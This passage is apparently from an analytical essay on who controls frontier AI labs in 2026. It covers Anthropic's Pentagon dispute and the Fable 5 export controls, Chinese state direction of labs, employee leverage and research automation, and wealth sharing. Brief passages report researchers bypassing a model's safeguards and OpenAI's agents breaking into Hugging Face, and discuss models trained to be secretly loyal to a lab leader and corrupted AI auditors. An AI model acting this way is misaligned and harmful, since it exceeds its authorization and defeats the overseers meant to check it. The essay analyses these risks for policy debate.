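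Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the Act was aimed at deliberate subversion and didn't cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that a single government win was enough to expose contractors that rely on Claude to legal risk, whatever the California court decided. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

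Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities". But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, says the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The National Security Agency had also begun using the company's Mythos model, which can hack, by April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites.

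### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government got its way much faster when it used export controls. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. On 12 June, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the directive. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

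Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but still worked with the government to train a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more requests for harmless programming help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

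The government and Anthropic disagree about how this began. In Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael says that Anthropic refused to pull back a model whose safeguards had failed, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's statements mention no earlier request. Either way, the government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product within hours.

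The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 may also have influenced OpenAI. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI might have been cautious anyway, but it had just seen that a less cautious lab could face restrictions.

Critics thought the directive was arbitrary. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company for describing its product as a weapon. Both could be right, since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos gave officials a reason to act, and its quarrel with the Pentagon may have given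 them a motive to target it.

### What each side could force the other to do

The two disputes show how much officials could do without Anthropic's cooperation.

| What the government might want | What it could do alone | What it needed from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To use a model it already had | Run the model, unseen by Anthropic | Permission under the contract |
| To stop others using a model | Bar foreigners from it, which in practice closed it to everyone | Obedience to the directive |
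| A changed or newer model | Test what Anthropic delivered, or buy from a rival | Researchers and compute to train it |
| The work of Anthropic's staff | Keep foreign employees away from a model | Willing employees |

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits on military use. It couldn't read the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have sued them, but only after finding out by other means.

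The department depended on Anthropic much more for future models. Nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. In 2025, for instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed Anthropic's help to stop a commercial version of Claude from refusing some of the agency's legitimate requests. The appeals court used this dependence as an argument against Anthropic. It was also the source of Anthropic's bargaining power, because a state that seized every copy of Claude would have a model that rivals would soon overtake.

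Anthropic couldn't force the government to do much either. It couldn't make the department buy Claude or accept its terms, and even its victory in California didn't win back its military business. It could only withhold its work, which mattered less because OpenAI was willing to supply the military.

### What officials gained from other measures in 2026

Most of the year's other measures gave officials more information about labs without letting them make the labs' decisions.

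The executive order of 2 June lets labs volunteer new models for review and sets up classified tests run by the National Security Agency. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted a review window of only 14 days. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly rules out requiring licenses or approval for AI models. The order therefore provides only oversight, and only of labs that agree to it. Ten days after it was issued, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose what amounted to a ban on Fable 5. The government can thus still use an older law to stop a model, even though it has promised not to require licenses.

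On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, have outsiders audit the results and let an independent committee of each board enforce any fixes, so officials gained no control over the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding".

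The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced five days later, coordinates federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its members matter more than its formal powers. Michael, a vice chair, handles relations with the labs and how they report incidents. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony. So far the force has brought more oversight, and Michael has made a threat, telling his interviewers that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and that the executive branch had many other tools.

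California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, a judge could impose penalties or order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would give the court some control over safety practices, but neither the judge nor the state's lawyers would decide what OpenAI builds. So far, the suit has only increased scrutiny of the company.

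Amodei's November proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would do more than any of these. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside frontier labs and lets the government block risky training. The first three measures are oversight, but the power to block training would shift control to officials, who could stop a lab from making its next model, though they couldn't tell it what to make. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established labs shape the rules to suit themselves.

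The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's position in June, when it supported letting the government block unsafe releases but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical evidence. A lab may accept such a veto partly because it also binds competitors. That gives Sacks's objection some force, but the officials who hold the veto would still have real power.

### How China directs its labs

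The Chinese government intervenes more directly, especially in where people work and whom companies deal with. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures make it harder for skilled people to leave with what they know, though they don't make anyone do good research.

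The state has also influenced which chips labs use, though technical problems have limited that influence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, the lab went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. The next month, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips made for the Chinese market.

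Chinese local governments have mostly bought minority stakes in AI labs. State-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, for example, invested in the AI developer Zhipu in March 2025. A stake gives officials income and access to management, but the Cairo Review's account suggests they can already steer a lab without owning any of it.

The clearest use of state power was China's intervention in a foreign deal. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent company that was founded in China and had moved to Singapore, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and the Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the state planning commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus builds on other companies' models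 and doesn't train frontier models itself, so the government apparently cares about more than the frontier labs.

Anthropic could publish its objections, sue the government in two courts and largely win one of the cases, all while continuing to sell to everyone else. A Chinese founder who can't leave the country has no comparable way to resist. But in most of the Chinese cases, as with the Fable 5 directive, officials stopped people from travelling, buying or selling. There is much less public evidence of officials choosing how a lab trains its models, beyond rules on what those models may say. Much of what is known comes from anonymous sources, so outsiders may be missing both less visible orders and cases where a lab got what it wanted.

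### Whether states win whenever they decide to act

Much of what happened in 2026 supports the view that states win whenever they decide to act. Federal agencies dropped Claude within days of a social media post. Export controls led to the removal of Fable 5 within hours, and to new safeguards and promises of help within three weeks. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and later deferred to the government on national security. In China, the state stopped a multibillion-dollar sale by a company that had already moved abroad.

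Yet nine months after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon still doesn't have the unrestricted use of Claude that it originally wanted. A judge struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, and the company later went public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Even while officials called Anthropic a threat, other parts of the government wanted its newest models.

Both readings fit the evidence if we separate stopping a lab from directing it. A state can stop a lab quickly because it only has to control sales, servers or borders. It can direct a lab only if people who can train the next model cooperate. If this is right, a government is well placed to keep AI out of a company's hands but less able to get the most capable AI for itself, at least while humans still do the important research. Automated research would weaken that limit by making the researchers easier to replace.

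Rival suppliers only partly limit the state's power over labs. Customers can keep working when the government shuts out one lab, and no single lab becomes a convenient target. But rivals also made it easy for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI instead. A lab far ahead of all others would have more power to refuse, but the government would also have more reason to compel it, because there would be no substitute.

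Courts are slow compared with AI development. Judge Lin granted temporary relief within a month, but the case was still unresolved after nine. If AI is improving twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, nine months now bring as much progress as a year and a half did before. The models in dispute may no longer be in use by the time a court issues a final judgment.

The US government also didn't try as hard as it could have. It didn't use the Defense Production Act, seize anything or ask Congress for new powers. Anthropic's success in keeping its two restrictions is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if officials believed that a lab was about to become more powerful than they were.

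### The cost of giving officials more oversight

More government oversight can make it harder for company executives to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Suppose a government places inspectors inside Larkfield, the invented lab. They might discover that its chief executive has trained the model to be secretly loyal to him. But they would also tell the president what the model can do, perhaps before Congress or the public knew. A president who wanted a model secretly loyal to himself could use the same inspectors to pass on demands and check that Larkfield had met them.

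The Anthropic dispute involved this choice. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His concern is reasonable, because nobody elected Amodei, and an army that needs a supplier's permission to act is not fully under democratic control. But mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would also be most useful to a president who wanted to rule without the public's consent. Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups depends on removing people who might refuse an order, and a company that won't supply AI for surveillance or weapons of this kind is another party that can refuse.

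A supplier's contract is a weak safeguard, though. Anthropic couldn't detect a breach of its terms, and another lab accepted the government's terms. Laws that forbid these uses and let judges and legislators check what the military does would protect the public better. Anthropic's position makes most sense as a substitute for rules that don't yet exist.

The trade-off is less severe when officials can inspect a lab or block a dangerous model but can't give the AI orders. An inspector can find a secret loyalty in a model without having the power to replace it with another. But officials could still gain control through selective blocking, if they approved models from labs that accept their demands and held up the rest until only obedient labs remained. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation and Judge Henderson's warning about the next supplier suggest that this danger is real.

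Officials would find it harder to single out a critic if every frontier lab faced the same published tests and could challenge a decision in days rather than months. If the test results went to Congress as well as the president, no single official would control what the government knew. Each of these protections would slow a decision to stop a dangerous model, which is a serious drawback if AI is improving quickly. Officials could reduce the delay by imposing a short emergency halt that expires unless a court extends it.

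## Whether lab employees keep any leverage

For now, both a lab's leaders and any state that wants to direct the lab need the people who can train its next model. Skills that are hard to replace give these employees influence over what the lab does, and being present while the work happens lets them refuse an order or report what they have seen. Their wealth comes from their shares, so AI could make them rich without making them powerful.

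An employee can have shares, votes or inside information without having the others. If an engineer at Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, loses her job to an AI system, she keeps her shares but can no longer see what the company is training. A contractor with no shares might read the only log file that exposes a plot. Anthropic's staff hold options worth almost as much as the founders' stake, but they have very few votes.

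Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI lab, shows how a lab's founders and staff can end up with money instead of control over their technology. As Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014 on the conditions that militaries would never use their technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence they built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed. The Pentagon can now use DeepMind's models for classified work.

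### The revolt that reinstated Sam Altman

The best evidence that lab staff have power comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

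The employees' threat to leave worked because OpenAI could not have replaced them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes this to supply and demand. A technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but few people can advance the frontier, and the best earned $5 million a year or more. Without nine-tenths of its staff, the board would have controlled little beyond some model weights.

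But the revolt is a poor precedent for staff restraining a lab's leader, because employees used their power to restore one and defeat the board that was supposed to supervise him. They also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It would be much harder to get 700 people to threaten to resign in protest at a plan that a popular chief executive supported and that would make them richer.

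### What protests and letters achieved

Staff disputes with their leaders have mostly been over military work, and staff have been losing. In 2019, widespread employee protests led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, but the contract went to Palantir and the work continued. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

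In early 2026, about a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon terms that Anthropic had rejected. They signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive not to provide AI for classified work at all. Lovely reports that both companies still signed Pentagon deals for "any lawful use".

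Some staff at Google DeepMind concluded that letters were not enough, and in May its UK employees voted to unionise. Talks with the company about voluntary recognition failed, and on 12 November two unions asked a government committee to let them hold a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people in London, and that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A contract with that right would give staff more leverage than any of the letters, because they could use it without first persuading hundreds of colleagues to risk their jobs.

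The largest letter was "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). An unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that many staff thought it risky to put their names to a letter, even one their bosses supported.

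Lab leaders also supported the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic endorsed it publicly. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. They also didn't agree on much beyond the text. One Google researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

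The letter made it respectable for people at rival labs to talk about slowing down together, but it is weak evidence that staff can make a lab do something its leaders oppose. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace development. September's White House accord didn't include the tools the letter requested.

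### What people gain and lose by resigning

An employee who resigns can reach a large audience. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him and stayed at the company.

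Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Few people would give up so much, and paying staff in shares that vest later gives them a good reason to keep quiet. Coxon also accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself. A researcher who resigns can no longer refuse an order or see the next model, and the lab may replace them with someone less worried.

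Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team had also left in February, warning publicly that "the world is in peril". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped building more capable models afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that labs did make new commitments in September, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Coxon's resignation probably added to the pressure for these commitments, but the letter and the break-in did too.

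Staying and reporting from the inside is risky. The same blog warns that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, and that people who complain internally before going to the press are easy to identify. It also says that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October over a leak, and that the accusations against them now seem false. That account is unconfirmed, and the blog advocates for staff to organise.

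### How much research OpenAI's agents can do

This leverage depends on labs needing their staff. The most detailed public evidence on how much they do comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update to a September report of the same name. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

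The rate depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian account of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

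The headline figure of 46% is the success rate on tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what staff delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Suppose a research team at Larkfield does 1,000 hours of work a week, of which 300 hours are tasks that take two to four hours each. The team gives 60% of these to agents, which complete 46% of them:

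300 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 83 hours

If checking the agents' work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the team spends 18 hours on checks and saves about 65 hours, or 6.5% of its week, on tasks of this length. Agents would also save time on shorter and longer tasks, but the total could still be far below 46%.

A project also succeeds only if many kinds of task go right. An agent that had to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to run the finished model would manage all three about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25), assuming success at each were independent. People therefore have to step in somewhere on almost every project. In September, OpenAI found that more than half of even the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

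Some outsiders think the figures show how far AI still has to go. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the data in their favour. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

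OpenAI has also used the time it saved to do more research rather than the same research with fewer people. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Between January and September, the human effort it recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77%, partly through hiring.

Other answers from OpenAI's staff, however, suggest that an ordinary colleague is already becoming easier to do without, though the questions were hypothetical. The company asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

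### Why an automated lab would be easier to capture

A lab could shed most of its researchers without anyone planning to seize power. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, keeping a human in the process slows it down, and a lab that keeps its staff out of loyalty risks falling behind one that doesn't. Agents can still be expensive. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by agent use each ran at least $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, slightly more than the cost per working day of a researcher paid $5 million a year. But the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly.

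Each person who leaves, or who stays but no longer sees the important work, is one fewer potential witness. Suppose that everyone who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is:

- with 300 people: 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%
- with 20 people: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%
- with 5 people: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

People influence each other, so their chances of talking aren't independent, and five close allies of a chief executive would probably be less willing to talk than five random employees. Both facts make the small group safer for a plotter than the calculation implies.

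Employees' leverage also depends on which jobs disappear first. Agents do best at monitoring training runs, and a person doing that job might notice somebody training a model towards a secret loyalty. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but fewer colleagues hear what other teams are doing.

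Automation also reduces the number of people a leader would need to win over. Today dozens or hundreds of staff may see some part of a major release, and a leader who wanted to corrupt it would have to deceive or persuade many of them. In an automated lab, the leader might need only the head of security's help. Having fewer staff would also make the lab more vulnerable to outsiders. A politician could threaten three executives much more easily than 3,000 engineers, and a foreign government or a criminal group would have fewer people to bribe. Without employees, nobody would protest on the leaders' behalf, as OpenBrain's staff do in *AI 2027*. Leaders who automate their lab might therefore lose control of it to someone else.

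Boards, auditors, regulators and journalists would also lose a source of information, since they learn much of what they know about labs from staff. If AI also wrote the incident reports, they might see only what the leaders wanted them to see. Sharma and Monalisa argue in the Indian Express that the public shouldn't have to rely on employees speaking out. They are right, but employees are often the only witnesses until outside inspectors have similar access.

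Automation could also strengthen oversight for a while, because a lab may want to hire more researchers when each becomes more productive by directing many agents. OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. In other industries, however, employment has often risen early in automation and then fallen sharply once machines could do nearly the whole job. The rise may be especially short in AI research, where the returns from hiring diminish quickly because researchers compete for the same compute.

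AI could do some of the monitoring that is lost when a lab has fewer employees to notice misconduct. Thousands of AI auditors could read every change to a lab's models and report anything suspicious, which no human team could do. This could be a strong safeguard, but only if the lab's leader can't control the auditors. A leader who can train a model to be secretly loyal to him can probably do the same to the model that checks it. The auditors would have to come from another lab, or report directly to a regulator or an independent part of the board. Leaders might accept such checks out of self-interest, because they would also make it harder for someone else to seize the lab.

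### Which employees would stay influential, and for how long

Staff have the least leverage if they work outside research or do work that AI agents already do well, such as monitoring and technical support. At Meta, over 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). The company cut about 10% of its workforce the month the petition began.

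Researchers who choose which ideas to pursue will probably stay influential for longer. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came from conversations with an agent. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output in August. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out that companies are competing for the very few people who can direct research, even as they race to automate it. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

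People who control access to the weights, approve releases or test models for hidden loyalties might also remain important, because a lab may want human judgement in those roles even after AI could do the work. But these groups might total only a few dozen people at each lab, and they would be close to the leadership or part of it.

Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but expects people to supervise it. Naam's figures suggest a slower change, while METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests a faster one. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. A reasonable guess is that most research staff will keep real bargaining power through 2027, then lose it quickly once an automated researcher can work without their corrections.

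They could use that time to win protections that would outlast their jobs. An independent board seat or permanent access for outside inspectors would still be valuable after the jobs were gone, unlike a right to refuse certain projects. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that staff at rival labs could agree to strike if either company built a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, so that neither company would fall behind because its staff refused to build one, though it says such a deal might not be legal.

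Staff who already own shares could stay rich long after losing their influence, and replacing them might even make their shares more valuable by cutting the lab's costs. If the lab no longer needed many people by 2028, someone who joined that year might get neither shares nor influence.

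## Whether those who control AI would share its benefits

Lab employees who lose their influence may still own shares in the lab. Most people own little stock, so if AI made their work worth much less, they would depend on what those who control AI chose to give them or had already promised them. A theory in political science about when rulers share wealth suggests that those who control AI would share little. A more hopeful argument is that AI will produce so much wealth that sharing it will cost them almost nothing.

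### Why some rulers share widely

The theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues. They assume that leaders mainly want to stay in power, and that each needs the support of a *winning coalition*, which may be a few generals and businessmen in a dictatorship or many millions of voters in a democracy. A leader can reward supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods that everyone receives, such as clean water or honest courts.

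Suppose a leader can spend 100 on either cash for supporters or clean water worth 0.01 to every person in the country. Ten generals would much rather have the cash, which comes to 10 each. A million supporters would get only 0.0001 each in cash, too little to buy anyone's loyalty, and the water would be worth a hundred times as much to each of them. The two options are equally good when the coalition has 10,000 members, because 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. A leader who needs more supporters than that should pay for the water, even if they care nothing about public health.

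Supporters are also cheaper when they are easy to replace. In the theory, the *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. If it has 100 members and a rival needs only 10 of them, a supporter who helps the rival to power has a 10% chance of a place in the new coalition. That place would pay at most 10, so switching sides is worth:

10 × 10% = 1

The leader can therefore keep all ten supporters by paying each slightly more than 1, and have almost 90 left. If the selectorate had only 20 members, the chance would be 50%. The leader would then have to pay each supporter 5 and would have 50 left.

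The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that powerful people in dictatorships often have their own sources of power, so they don't lose everything when the ruler falls. A general with loyal troops can demand much more than the formula implies. This is a good objection to the theory when it is applied to past dictatorships, but AI could weaken it, because a general whose troops are machines that obey the ruler has no power base.

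### How AI could shrink the coalition

Rulers have needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes. Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups covers soldiers and officials. Losing workers' taxes would change whom a government depends on for money.

Anthropic (2026) points out in its June economic policy framework that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. The table shows what happens if labour's share of income falls from 55% to 10%.

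| Tax, as a share of national income | Labour's share 55% | Labour's share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| From work | 16.5% | 3% |
| From capital | 6.75% | 13.5% |
| Total | 23.25% | 16.5% |

Workers now supply 71% of the government's revenue, and afterwards they would supply 18%. If output also tripled, the government would still collect more than twice as much as before. It would need its workers much less, and the owners of AI companies and data centres would become the taxpayers it had to avoid upsetting.

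This economic change doesn't by itself remove voters from the winning coalition. Retired Americans do little paid work, yet Social Security is the federal government's largest programme, partly because so many of them vote. A president who can lose an election has to please many people, however little they produce. The coalition shrinks only if the ruler can also ignore or rig elections, which automated soldiers and officials could help a ruler do. The economic change makes ignoring or rigging elections more tempting, because a ruler who ignored the public would no longer risk a strike that emptied the treasury.

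The leaders of an AI lab already rely on a small coalition. At Anthropic, for example, any four of the seven founders can decide most shareholder votes. For now, the founders also need customers, suppliers and a government that tolerates them.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already rely on revenue that takes few workers to produce. In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a world run on AI labour to countries that depend on oil. A government that can pay its army from oil sales has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give governments and companies everywhere the same incentive.

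*Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) explains that a leader who fears a revolt can either provide more public goods, to buy off potential rebels, or restrict the public goods that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by the same researchers, reports related tests in which governments tended to choose repression when their revenue needed little work from citizens. A government that could not function without its people's work would take a bigger risk by repressing them.

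Oil also seems to help autocrats stay in power. Brausmann and Grieg found, in data on more than 500 leaders, that discoveries of oil and other resources made leaders' hold on power more stable. In their model, the new wealth lets leaders build a stronger army and leads opponents to wait longer before attacking. Earlier studies mostly measured oil income or exports, which a government can partly control by pumping more or less. Discoveries depend more on luck, so they give better evidence that the oil itself helped leaders stay in power.

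There is less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Aslaksen (2013) found that resource wealth kept leaders in office longer in autocracies but not in democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, some as far back as 1800, and found that relying on oil and minerals didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Its oil fund is now worth about $2.2 trillion, and the returns contribute more to the national budget than oil production does.

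If AI income worked like oil income, it would mostly strengthen whatever government a country already had. People in a democracy like Norway would benefit, while people living under a dictator would be worse off. But even with its oil income, Norway's government needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, serve in its army and run most of its economy. No country has yet tested whether democratic institutions survive when the government doesn't need its people's work at all.

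The Gulf monarchies show that people can share in the benefits without sharing control. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax and receive generous public services, though they have little say over who governs them. The rulers also decide who counts as a citizen. Nearly nine-tenths of the people in each country are foreigners, who get far less.

### Whether abundance would make rulers generous

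AI might create so much wealth that even a selfish ruler would share some of it. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If AI raised it tenfold, the people in control could keep 90% and still give away as much as the whole world produces today, or about $12,500 a year for each of 8 billion people. A family of four would receive $50,000, more than most families in the world now live on.

One generous person might be enough. If ten people each owned a tenth of this larger economy, any one of them could provide the whole $12,500. Some lab leaders, including Anthropic's founders, have already pledged to give away most of their equity.

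In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a more cautious version of the argument. He expects fast growth to create a tax base large enough for everyone to prosper, but he fears that the economy could get stuck with extreme growth and extreme inequality.

A ruler would lose far more by sharing wealth if several powers were competing. Suppose two equally large rivals reinvest everything they produce and double their output every year. If one instead gave away 10% of its output each year, it would grow by 90% a year. After ten years, its output would have grown 613-fold and its rival's 1,024-fold, leaving it only about 60% as large. A ruler who feared being conquered or outgrown might decide that this is too much to give up, even with more wealth than any country has today.

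Rich countries' past behaviour isn't encouraging either. In the early 1960s, the main donor countries gave about 0.5% of their national income as development aid. They have become several times richer since, yet in 2024 they gave 0.33%. The economist Nancy Qian found that the poorest fifth of countries receive only about 2% to 5% of aid in any year.

Even so, after tenfold growth, a small share of the economy would be worth a lot. If the people in control gave away only 0.33% of a $1,000 trillion economy, everyone in the world would get about $410 a year. That would matter a great deal to someone in extreme poverty, but it would barely help an American who had lost a well-paid job.

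### How easily a ruler could take the gift back

A ruler can stop a monthly payment at any time but can't take back an education or a cure that someone has already received, although they can stop providing these to the next generation. The more people rely on regular payments, the more power the payer has over them, because the payer can easily threaten to cut off a critic's income.

Even democracies cut such payments. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a fund and pays each resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. Alaskans could at least vote for candidates who opposed the cut. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and his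 successor had promised to restore the full dividend, though legislators have usually paid less than the old formula required.

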